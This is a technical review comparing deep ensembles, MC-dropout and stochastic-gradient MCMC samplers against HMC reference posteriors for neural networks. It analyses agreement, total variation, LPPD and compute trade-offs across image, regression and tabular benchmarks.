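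The threshold of 1.1 is also fairly loose. If each chain is equivalent to m independent draws, R̂ is roughly 1 + 1/m, so chains equivalent to only ten draws each would reach the threshold. Comparing one chain's predictions with those of the other two is a more direct check. They agree on the top class for 94.0% of test images, and the total variation between them is 0.074.

That is a large gap for 240 draws against 480. Treat each image as a choice between two classes, and let s be the posterior standard deviation of the probability. If each chain is worth m independent draws, the expected total variation is about

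$$0.8\,s\sqrt{\frac1m+\frac1{2m}}.$$

With s = 0.2, a value of 0.074 implies m ≈ 7. Even with s = 0.5, the largest possible value, m is only about 44. Either successive draws are strongly correlated or the chains occupy regions where the predictions differ somewhat.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) mentions the same objection from Sharma and colleagues, that the draws may not represent the true posterior faithfully because different chains agree too little. Izmailov and colleagues were more optimistic. In their draft, splitting a fixed amount of computation between two chains was only slightly better than running one, and a third chain added almost nothing. They concluded that a single chain can move through connected regions whose networks make quite different predictions. Both observations can be true, because one chain may capture most of the variety found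 by three, while all three miss other regions.

*This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, a forum post from about four years later, correctly argues that good mixing in predictions does not show good mixing in weights. It then suggests that the chains jump rapidly between basins and so give too much weight to small ones that generalise poorly. This is hard to reconcile with how HMC works, because the accept-or-reject step leaves the posterior unchanged, so a chain that moved freely between basins would spend the right share of its time in each. The more plausible failure is that a chain hardly ever leaves its region. The post also assumes that HMC generalises worse than ordinary training, but that was true only for corrupted images. On ordinary test images, HMC did much better than a single trained network.

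If the three chains differ from one another at random, their pooled average should lie about 0.035 in total variation from the average of a great many such chains. This follows from the gap of 0.074, because the squared error of the three-chain average is 2/9 of the squared gap between one chain and the average of the other two. An error of that size would raise every other method's score a little but would rarely change their order. A region that all three chains missed could change the order, however.

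### Ensembles against SGLD and SGHMC

The table gives the scores from Izmailov and colleagues on the ordinary test images. Higher agreement and lower total variation are better.

| Method | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| SGHMC | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGHMC with cyclical step sizes | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| One HMC chain, against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 |

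In the text of their preprint, Izmailov and colleagues wrote that ensembles came closer to HMC than SGLD and SGHMC did on total variation, but their table shows the reverse. The abstract of the published version describes ensembles as "similarly close to HMC as standard SGLD", which fits the table better. A difference of 0.005 means that the ensemble misplaces an extra half a percentage point of probability on an average image, which few users would notice. The more important result may be that all four methods are clearly further from HMC than one HMC chain is from the others.

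The settings of the mini-batch samplers could easily have moved their results by more than 0.005. Izmailov and colleagues chose those settings for accuracy on validation data, which need not give the closest match to the posterior. In their draft, SGLD with a step size of 0.000001 matched HMC's distribution of confidence well, but tripling the step made its predictions noticeably less confident than HMC's, which is the direction expected from theory. The ensemble was more confident than HMC.

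The ensemble's score also depends on how it is trained. Balabanov and colleagues trained 50 networks of the same design, but set the weight decay from the Bayesian objective and did not stop training early. Their plain ensemble reached an agreement of 92.5% and a total variation of 0.100, better than the published SGLD and SGHMC results and about level with the cyclical version. Retraining the ensemble changed its total variation by 0.015, three times the gap between the original ensemble and SGLD, so the order in the table can't be treated as a stable property of the methods.

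The cyclical sampler's lead over plain SGHMC is 0.010, which fits the purpose of its large steps, but the same caution about tuning applies.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues also tested the methods on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five intensities. HMC classified 70.9% of these images correctly, compared with 77.0% for the ensemble and 78.8% for SGLD, although many people had expected Bayesian averaging to help most on such inputs. According to the draft, lowering the temperature, which narrows the posterior, removed HMC's disadvantage on noisy images.

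Izmailov, Nicholson, Lotfi and Wilson explained this later in 2021, in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. The cause is weights that the training data don't constrain. In photographs of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are black in every training image. A weight attached to such a pixel never affects the training loss, so HMC correctly draws it from the prior. This does no harm until a test image has noise in the corner. The random weight then multiplies the noise and passes it to the rest of the network.

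Suppose 100 pixels were always zero in training, and each receives noise with standard deviation 0.5 at test time. If the weights on these pixels have their prior variance of 1/5, the noise adds a random term to a hidden unit's input with variance 100 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2. In an ordinarily trained network, weight decay shrinks these weights towards zero, so the noise has almost no effect.

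Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs are usually similar, so some combinations of pixels in a small patch stay close to zero. Pixel noise makes these combinations large but blur does not, which is why the damage depends on the type of corruption. The proposed remedy is a prior that gives first-layer weights a smaller variance in directions where the training images hardly vary.

The same mechanism made HMC look good in toy regression, where weights that the training data did not constrain gave wide intervals outside the training range, as intended. On corrupted images, the label is usually still recognisable, but these unconstrained weights destroy information that the network needs. The usefulness of the posterior's width away from the data therefore depends on whether the prior describes the kind of change that occurs.

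The result also shows that SGLD was not sampling the same distribution as HMC. If its draws had the same spread as HMC's along those directions, it should have lost accuracy on noisy images too, but its accuracy was nearly eight points higher than HMC's. A good result on corrupted data can therefore be a sign of an inaccurate sampler.

### Dropout against the same draws

Seligmann and colleagues made the comparison missing from the original study. They trained the same type of network, with a dropout rate of 0.1 after every linear and convolutional layer, and made 50 passes per image. Their ensembles had five members. On the ordinary test images, agreement with HMC was 92.0% for MC-dropout and 92.3% for the ensembles, a difference within the error bars. MC-dropout was closer to HMC in total variation, at 0.132 against 0.144 for the ensembles.

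The comparison gives dropout ten times as many samples, so some of the ensemble's disadvantage could be sampling error. One can estimate how much from the scores of single networks, which are ensembles with M = 1. If the squared total variation follows the usual form, b² + v/M, then the single-network score of 0.172 and the five-member score of 0.144 on ordinary images give b = 0.136, and 50 members would score 0.137. This is approximate because total variation averages absolute differences, not squares. The table repeats the calculation for three levels of corruption.

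| Images | Single network | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 50, estimated | MC-dropout, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.137 | 0.132 |
| Corruption level 1 | 0.238 | 0.196 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| Corruption level 3 | 0.309 | 0.253 | 0.239 | 0.232 |
| Corruption level 5 | 0.390 | 0.310 | 0.289 | 0.277 |

At equal M, MC-dropout loses most of its lead, though it is still slightly ahead by these estimates. It does much better here than one would expect from the toy experiments or the one-weight regression. It also needed only one training run, while the ensemble in the fourth column needed 50.

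One reason to be careful with this comparison is that these networks were trained toward a somewhat different target. The ensemble classified 94.4% of the ordinary images correctly and HMC only 90.3%, so the two had to disagree on at least 4.1% of images, however good the ensemble's uncertainty was. The higher accuracy probably comes from training on randomly altered images, which the HMC run did not use. Total variations from this study are therefore not comparable with those of Izmailov and colleagues.

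The other reason is that MC-dropout resembles HMC partly because it fails where HMC fails. At the highest corruption level, HMC classified 59.2% of images correctly, MC-dropout 62.9%, a single network trained without dropout 68.9% and the ensemble 73.3%. The ensemble would be the better choice for classifying corrupted images, even though it is further from the HMC reference.

The dropout ensembles of Balabanov and colleagues, which had done worse than plain ensembles on toy data, did considerably better on CIFAR-10. Each ensemble had 50 networks, again with one dropout mask per network.

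| Test images | Measure | Plain ensemble | Dropout ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Agreement | 92.5% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total variation | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Agreement | 79.8% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | Total variation | 0.206 | 0.164 |
| CIFAR-100 | Agreement | 71.4% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Total variation | 0.298 | 0.222 |

CIFAR-100 is a harder set of images of the same size, with 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, the dropout ensemble comes nearly as close to the three chains as one HMC chain does to the other two. The reversal from the toy problems makes sense because a large network has many units that can take over from a dropped one. Balabanov and colleagues also found that using more masks per network changed little, so most of the variety came from the separate training runs.

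But the dropout rate was tuned to match HMC, and the plain ensemble has no comparable setting. On corrupted images, the dropout ensemble's better match again came with lower accuracy, 76.3% against 78.5%.

Seligmann and colleagues saw a similar gain when they combined the methods without tuning them to match HMC. On the ordinary images, an ensemble of MC-dropout networks had a total variation from HMC of 0.116, lower than either the plain ensemble or MC-dropout alone. Ensembles of Gaussian approximations, each fitted around a separately trained solution, came closest to HMC in their study, at 0.107. These results support using several starting points and also sampling around each solution.

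### A competition scored against HMC

The goal of a NeurIPS 2021 competition was to match HMC as closely as possible, so entrants had a reason to tune for the posterior rather than for accuracy. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) reports hundreds of submissions, and all the winning approximations covered several modes. The organisers took this as evidence that representing multiple modes matters and that ensembles should be counted among Bayesian methods.

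The competition's website, *neurips bdl competition*, lists two tracks. The light track used CIFAR-10, and the extended track added medical images, eye scans from people with diabetes, and regression problems with gaps in the training data. The light track required a network modelled on AlexNet, an older and simpler design than the residual network, so its reference draws must come from a separate HMC run. This makes the competition a partly independent test. Team ApproxBayes' *Neurips* (2021) reports that the team won both tracks.

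The competition shows how well people could match the HMC predictions when that was their goal. It is weaker evidence about the four standard methods, because the winners designed new approximations, and their success may be due as much to careful tuning as to coverage of modes.

### The toy ranking at a larger scale

Ensembles led in the toy experiment by Gustafsson and colleagues, but on CIFAR-10 they are nearly tied with the samplers, and changing how the ensemble is trained is enough to reverse their order. MC-dropout, which did poorly in most of the toy comparisons, performs about as well as an ensemble in the one large study that includes both. No published table compares all four methods on this network under one training procedure, so a full ranking would have to combine studies whose networks differ by several points of accuracy.

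Differences in computation may explain part of the change. In the toy experiment, the chains did worse than small ensembles despite far more training. In the draft by Izmailov and colleagues, an SGLD chain ran for 4,200 epochs and produced 480 samples. Training fifty networks for 300 epochs each, the length that Seligmann and colleagues used, would take 15,000 epochs in total. If the final SGLD run was of similar length, it matched the ensemble with less than a third of the training, although it needed almost ten times as many forward passes per image. Theory predicts this trade-off between a long chain and many separate networks.

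Work on more recent references has focused on checking convergence rather than on using larger networks. The reference in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), for example, passed a test on data drawn from the prior, but only for a very small network. Running the same test for CIFAR-10 would mean repeating the whole HMC run for many artificial datasets, which currently takes too much computation. For now, the best available reference for a large network is a set of three chains that disagree on the top class of about one image in 17.

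## Comparisons on held-out data without a reference posterior

Researchers have not run HMC on most networks used in practice, so they have to compare methods by their scores on held-out data. A high score does not show that a method is close to the posterior. But held-out tests can show how many networks, dropout passes or draws are worth averaging, even when each network has millions of weights.

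### Synthetic training streets and real test streets

After their toy experiment, Gustafsson and colleagues compared ensembles with MC-dropout on two driving tasks. In depth completion, a network receives a camera image and a few laser distance measurements, and predicts a mean and a variance for the distance at every pixel. In street-scene segmentation, a network assigns each pixel to one of 19 classes, such as road or car. The team trained every network on computer-generated scenes and tested it on real photographs, so the test inputs differed systematically from the training data.

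One of their scores, AUSE, measures only the ordering of the uncertainties. They remove the most uncertain pixels step by step and record how fast the error on the remaining pixels falls. They then compare the resulting curve with the one obtained by removing the pixels with the largest true errors first. AUSE is the area between the two curves, which is zero for a perfect ordering. A method can get a perfect AUSE even if all its uncertainties are far too small, so calibration needs a separate score.

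On depth completion, AUSE improved at a similar rate for ensembles and MC-dropout as the number of samples M grew from 1 to 32, and ensembles had the better AUSE throughout. The calibration error of ensembles also improved as M grew, but that of MC-dropout got steadily worse.

As M grows, the predicted mean becomes more accurate and the disagreement term grows, so the prediction intervals should cover more of the targets. If calibration gets worse as a result, the intervals were probably already too wide for many pixels. The dropout layers removed half their units on each pass, which could easily cause that much spread. A lower drop probability might have given a different curve, and Gustafsson and colleagues accept that careful tuning could close the gap on individual tasks.

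For segmentation, both methods improved on every score as M increased to 16. The ensembles' calibration error dropped sharply and then levelled off, as their predictions went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident. MC-dropout stopped improving while it was still somewhat overconfident. Training 16 ensemble members took 640,000 steps in total, compared with 60,000 for the dropout network.

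The segmentation result weakens the case that ensembles work because their members start from widely separated points, at least on this task. Most of each network was a ResNet101 that started from the same pretrained weights, and only the remaining layers started at random. Differences in those layers, the data order and the image crops were enough to produce useful disagreement among the members.

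The error bars at large M greatly understate the variation between independently trained ensembles, because the ensembles being compared overlap. For depth completion, Gustafsson and colleagues trained 33 networks and drew four different sets of 32, so any two sets had 31 networks in common.

### How many ensemble members a method is worth

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, introduced a common scale for such comparisons, called the deep ensemble equivalent. It is the number of independently trained networks an ensemble needs to match a method's test performance. For example, if 50 dropout passes score as well as an ensemble of two networks, their deep ensemble equivalent is 2. Most of the popular methods they tested on image classification averaged dozens of samples but performed only as well as an ensemble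 of a few networks.

They argued that log-likelihoods are comparable only after temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant T before the softmax. T is chosen to maximise the log-likelihood on separate data. A larger T makes all the predictions less confident without changing which class comes first.

For example, suppose one two-class network is right on 90% of inputs but always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99. Its average log loss is 0.470. Another network is right on 89% of inputs and always gives a probability of 0.89, so it has a lower loss of 0.347 despite being less accurate. The first network scores worse because it is overconfident, which temperature scaling can correct by fitting a single parameter, T. With T = 2.1, its probability of 0.99 becomes 0.90 and its loss falls to 0.325, below the second network's.

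Ashukha and colleagues found such reversals in practice. On ImageNet, averaging an ensemble's predictions over randomly altered copies of each test image lowered the ensemble's log-likelihood before temperature scaling but raised it afterwards. Scaling also reduced the advantage of dropout and several other Bayesian methods over ordinary networks, and in most cases eliminated it. The researchers also warned against comparing methods by how well each one's uncertainty identifies its own mistakes, because different methods make different mistakes and the detection problem therefore changes from one method to the next.

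Their scale can be applied to more recent results from Jordahn and colleagues, who trained 30 networks for each of five combinations of dataset and architecture and published scores for plain and dropout ensembles of up to 20 networks. If the score changes in proportion to 1/K between the published ensemble sizes K, a single dropout network scores as well as a plain ensemble of between 1.3 and 2.4 networks.

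These figures use log-likelihoods without temperature scaling, so they probably overstate the value of dropout. On CIFAR-10, a single dropout network from the smaller architecture had a calibration error of 0.010, against 0.032 for a single plain network, and scaling would remove part of that difference. The deep ensemble equivalent also leaves out training time. MC-dropout needs less training, because one run can match an ensemble of up to about two networks, but it needs more forward passes at prediction time. Jordahn and colleagues averaged 200 samples when they evaluated their Bayesian approximations, while two ensemble members need two forward passes.

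### Large ensembles with and without local spread

Jordahn and colleagues mainly tested whether an ensemble improves if it also samples around each member. They did not test SGLD or SGHMC. The closest method they tested was SWAG, which continues ordinary training from a finished network at a constant learning rate, fits a Gaussian to the weights along the path, and samples weights from it. They also tested Gaussian approximations for the last layer and more flexible versions of them. The table gives held-out log-likelihoods for the smaller CIFAR-10 network.

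| Networks trained | Plain ensemble | Ensemble with SWAG | Ensemble with MC-dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.222 | −0.180 | −0.181 |
| 2 | −0.175 | −0.160 | −0.162 |
| 5 | −0.151 | −0.149 | −0.152 |
| 10 | −0.143 | −0.145 | −0.149 |
| 20 | −0.139 | −0.143 | −0.147 |

Sampling around the solution helps a single network a lot, but the plain ensemble does better with ten or more members. The other image tasks show a similar trend. But MC-dropout ensembles stayed ahead at every size when predicting the sentiment of sentences and the energy of molecules. Jordahn and colleagues suggest that dropout prevented overfitting there, in which case the gain came from better training rather than from averaging over dropout masks.

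SWAG also takes extra computation. For this network, it added 100 epochs to the 100 epochs of ordinary training, so each SWAG member took as long to train as two plain members. At equal training time, the plain ensemble scored better, with −0.175 for two plain members against −0.180 for one SWAG member, and −0.139 for 20 plain members against −0.145 for ten SWAG members. These training times exclude the tuning of SWAG, which tried 21 learning rates for each network.

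Jordahn and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the reversal. Performance had stopped improving by 200 samples, so the Bayesian ensembles had enough samples. Weighting the members by their validation performance made no difference, because the best weights were almost exactly equal. Narrowing the Gaussian around each member, however, improved the ensemble in nearly every case they tried.

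Part of the reason is that they tuned the spread for each network separately. An average of well-calibrated networks tends to be underconfident, as in the earlier example with three calibrated members. As the ensembles grew from one network to 20, the calibration error of the plain ensemble fell from 0.032 to 0.009, while that of the SWAG ensemble rose from 0.009 to 0.018, which fits this explanation. The Bayesian ensembles remained slightly better at telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but the margin was very small with ten or more members.

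### One chain of 1,000 draws against 35 networks

A Bayesian deep ensemble replaces the fitted Gaussian with sampling. It trains several networks separately, starts a chain from each, discards the warm-up draws and averages the remaining draws from all the chains. Sommer and Rügamer tested this on the airfoil dataset, a small regression benchmark, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 units, about 700 weights in total. One chain of 1,000 draws reached the same LPPD as an ensemble of 35 networks, and ten chains did better.

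They also measured running time on ten processor cores. The 35 networks took longer than the chain even though they trained in parallel. Sommer and Rügamer report that, with current software and a good starting point, sampling takes roughly as long as the training before it, when it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. On that basis, the chain uses about as much computation as training two networks, while the ensemble requires training 35.

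The chain's deep ensemble equivalent of 35 is far higher than any in the image studies, but it uses 1,000 forward passes per prediction, about 29 times as many as an ensemble of 35 networks. This hardly matters for a network with 700 weights. For larger models, Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as for a single network, even when it runs in parallel. They recommend compressing the stored draws, which would reduce the computation but could introduce further error.

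The comparison changes several things at once, since the chain has more draws, a different sampler and a starting point from ordinary training. Sommer and colleagues' study of microcanonical sampling tests the sampler more cleanly. They ran every method from ten separately trained networks and kept 1,000 draws per chain, so neither the number of draws nor the warm start can explain the differences. The full-gradient runs had a budget of 60,000 steps per chain, and the version of SGHMC they used adapts the step size to each weight. The table gives LPPD for three regression datasets, where higher is better.

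| Sampler | Budget | Airfoil | Bike sharing | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcanonical, full gradients | Reference budget | 0.665 | 0.226 | 2.204 |
| SGHMC | Same number of steps | −0.176 | −0.092 | 0.062 |
| SGHMC | Same number of epochs | 0.177 | 0.145 | 1.063 |
| Microcanonical, mini-batches, rescaled noise | Same number of steps | 0.438 | 0.185 | 1.666 |
| Microcanonical, mini-batches, rescaled noise | Same number of epochs | 0.633 | 0.221 | 2.018 |

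The score depends heavily on the sampler. On airfoil, 10,000 draws from the best SGHMC run score 0.49 below the same number from the full-gradient sampler. Running SGHMC for longer without keeping more draws also raises its score considerably, as expected in theory when a chain's draws are strongly correlated. The result for the 35 networks therefore does not hold for SGHMC, even on the same dataset.

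### Stopping a chain early

If prediction is the bottleneck, a user needs to know how many draws to keep. *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (Sommer, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test that can end sampling early. For each chain, let θ₁ be the weights of a baseline network and L(θ) the likelihood of a fixed validation set under weights θ.

1. Draw a new set of weights θₖ and compute the ratio L(θₖ)/L(θ₁).
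2. Multiply this ratio into a running product,

$$E_k=\prod_{j=2}^{k}\frac{L(\theta_j)}{L(\theta_1)}.$$

3. Stop as soon as the product reaches 1/α, which is 100 for α = 0.01. If it never gets there within the budget, discard the chain.

If the draws were independent and their average likelihood were no higher than the baseline's, the running product, called an E-value, would have at most a probability α of ever reaching 1/α. The user could therefore check it after every draw without the extra false positives that repeated ordinary significance tests would produce. Draws from a chain are correlated, so the guarantee is only approximate.

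The baseline can be either the trained network the chain started from or the first draw after warm-up. The table gives the LPPD for each choice at α = 0.01, with the number of networks or draws in brackets.

| Task and network | Plain ensemble | Stopped, trained network as baseline | Stopped, first draw as baseline | All draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette images, vision transformer | −0.905 (16) | −0.755 (16) | −0.795 (158) | −0.759 (1,600) |
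| CIFAR-10, small residual network | −0.282 (32) | −0.251 (43) | −0.249 (312) | −0.235 (3,200) |
| Bike sharing, regression | 0.555 (16) | 0.727 (25) | 0.749 (64) | 0.763 (16,000) |
| Income, two classes | −0.305 (16) | No chain passed | −0.302 (33) | −0.300 (16,000) |

On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the 16 draws come from 16 different chains. They take the same time to evaluate as the plain ensemble and score 0.150 higher. The other 1,584 draws add nothing to the score, so the improvement must come from what happened between the end of training and the first kept draw. That includes the sampler's warm-up, so each chain used more computation than the ensemble member it started from.

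The small difference between 16 and 1,600 draws is no reason to prefer 16. The run with 158 draws scored lower than both, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths depend on when each chain stops. More draws helped on the other tasks. On CIFAR-10, 43 draws gave about two thirds of the total improvement over the plain ensemble, and on bike sharing, 25 draws gave about five sixths.

The test also stops so early partly because very small gains are enough to trigger it. The product reaches 100 once the summed log-likelihood has risen by log 100, or 4.6. With 1,000 validation examples, a single draw needs to improve the average log-likelihood by only 0.0046 per example. On the Imagenette test set, the average improvement from a trained network to the draw kept by the rule was 0.22. Stopping after one draw is therefore evidence that the draw beat the baseline, but it provides very little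 evidence about whether a second or a hundredth draw would improve the average.

On the income task, no chain beat the trained network it started from, so the rule would have kept the plain ensemble. But the average of all 16,000 draws scored slightly better than that ensemble, −0.300 against −0.305. The rule compares individual draws with the baseline, and draws that are individually worse can still give a better average. The effect was larger on the bike-sharing task. When sampling stopped, the average chain scored 0.432 on its own, compared with 0.444 for the average trained network, yet the combined score had risen from 0.555 to 0.727.

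Sommer and colleagues say that early stopping reduces compute by a factor of 10 to 60. That is about right for storage and prediction, but sampling falls by less because the warm-up still has to run. In the microcanonical study, whose code they used, the CIFAR-10 chains ran 5,000 warm-up steps and then kept one draw every 100 steps. With those settings, a chain that stops after ten draws takes 6,000 steps instead of 15,000, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

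### Step sizes and larger networks

The microcanonical study compares the samplers on two image tasks, with networks of 11 and 22 million weights. Each method used eight networks or chains for CIFAR-10 and four for Imagenette.

| Method | CIFAR-10 LPPD | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Imagenette LPPD | Imagenette accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | −0.303 | 90.0% | −0.986 | 76.9% |
| SGLD with cyclical step sizes | −0.258 | 91.4% | −0.782 | 76.4% |
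| SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.0% | −0.784 | 75.8% |
| Microcanonical, rescaled noise | −0.260 | 91.4% | −0.771 | 77.3% |

All three samplers have a higher LPPD than the plain ensemble. On CIFAR-10, each chain ran for 15,000 steps with batches of 512, or about 150 epochs on top of the original training. The cyclical sampler ran longer because its exploration phases were added to the common sampling budget. The plain ensemble did not receive this extra time, so the table cannot show whether using it to train more members would have worked better.

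The Imagenette results suggest that adding networks to a plain ensemble would not match the gain from sampling. In the stopping-rule study, a plain ensemble of 16 networks of the same size scored −0.905 on the same task. That is only 0.08 better than the four networks here, whereas sampling from four starting points gained about 0.2. If the two training set-ups are comparable, four chains score better than 16 networks.

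The improvement may have another explanation, though. On Imagenette, accuracy hardly changed with the microcanonical sampler and fell slightly with the other two, so nearly all of the improvement is in the predicted probabilities. Temperature scaling also changes the probabilities without changing accuracy, and it requires fitting one number instead of drawing hundreds of samples. Comparing each method at its best temperature, as Ashukha and colleagues recommend, would show how much of the gap remains.

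The samplers also need much more tuning than an ensemble. Sommer and colleagues searched over five to six orders of magnitude to find a step size for each sampler. They then tested initial step sizes spanning four orders of magnitude on a small language model with 10.8 million weights. All the samplers did best at 0.0002, which was also the learning rate for ordinary training. SGHMC's performance "degrades catastrophically" away from that value, while the microcanonical sampler, which adjusts its own step size, improved on the plain ensemble at every setting.

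That experiment suggests that the learning rate that worked in training is a practical first choice for SGHMC. But the match may not hold for other models or software, because the scale of a step depends on how the code defines the loss. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that all samplers with mini-batch gradients are highly sensitive to such settings and call for large studies of how to choose them.

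They also collected results from other groups to argue that sampling matches or beats ordinary optimisation. Not all of these results are relevant to ensembles. In one, a sampler with symmetric mini-batches had a log loss of 0.31 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.56 for a baseline that averages the weights along a training run into one network. An ensemble might have closed much of that gap. In another, applying SGHMC to part of the language model Llama 3 raised the score for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.80 to 0.95, but also raised the loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40.

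### Sampling on top of ensembles of tabular models

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (October 2026) reports a much less favourable result for sampling. It studies networks that learn from millions of synthetic tables and then predict on a new table in one forward pass, without further training. The researchers trained ensembles of these networks, started sampling chains from the members, and tested the results on 30 real classification datasets.

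The table gives the relative improvement in LPPD when the network receives 1,000 rows of each dataset. The ensembles have eight members, or four for the largest model, and the sampler is the microcanonical one with rescaled noise. The last column gives the estimated gain from doubling the ensemble, assuming that the remaining gain shrinks in proportion to 1/M.

| Model size | Ensemble over its average member | Sampling added to the ensemble | Estimated gain from doubling the ensemble |
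|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.10% | 0.27% | 0.22% |
| Small | 2.89% | 0.37% | 0.21% |
| Medium | 2.67% | 0.07% | 0.19% |
| Large | 1.69% | 0.27% | 0.28% |

Ensembles helped at every model size, and sampling added little. The columns start from different baselines, so they don't show that ensembles are ten times as effective as sampling. Sampling was applied to ensembles that had already made most of the gains available from averaging. On average, sampling looks about as good as doubling the number of members. With 10,000 rows, sampling again added at most 0.42%.

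SGHMC chains started from the ensemble members gave no reliable improvement, despite an extensive search over settings. The microcanonical sampler gained a little from the same starting points, so SGHMC probably failed to improve both because it has difficulty with these networks and because there was little left to gain.

The researchers also trained eight full-size networks, each for 27.5% of the steps used for the official model. The ensemble outperformed its average member on all 38 classification and 13 regression datasets in one benchmark. Its overall classification rating was 1,552, against 1,575 for the official model, a difference within the margin of error. Training the members in parallel took about 37% as long as the official run, but this requires enough hardware to train all eight at once. Together, the members used 2.2 times as many training steps as the official model, and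 each prediction takes eight passes instead of one.

Emanuel Sommer and David Rügamer co-wrote all four of the 2026 papers: the position paper, the stopping-rule study, the microcanonical study and the tabular study. The first three favour sampling, but they share code and test problems, so they are not independent confirmations. The tabular study is more persuasive on this point because its result goes against the position Sommer and Rügamer have argued for elsewhere. It also agrees with a separate group, Jordahn and colleagues, who found little benefit from local sampling in large ensembles.

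The amount of training data may explain why sampling helped so much on Imagenette and so little here. A vision transformer with 22 million weights can easily overfit a small set of photographs, and a chain that moves away from the overfitted solution may improve the predictions even if it samples the posterior badly. The tabular networks train on practically unlimited synthetic data, so there is less overfitting to undo. One could test this explanation by giving the plain ensemble the same extra epochs as the chains, with stronger regularisation and temperature scaling, and checking whether the gap on Imagenette closes.
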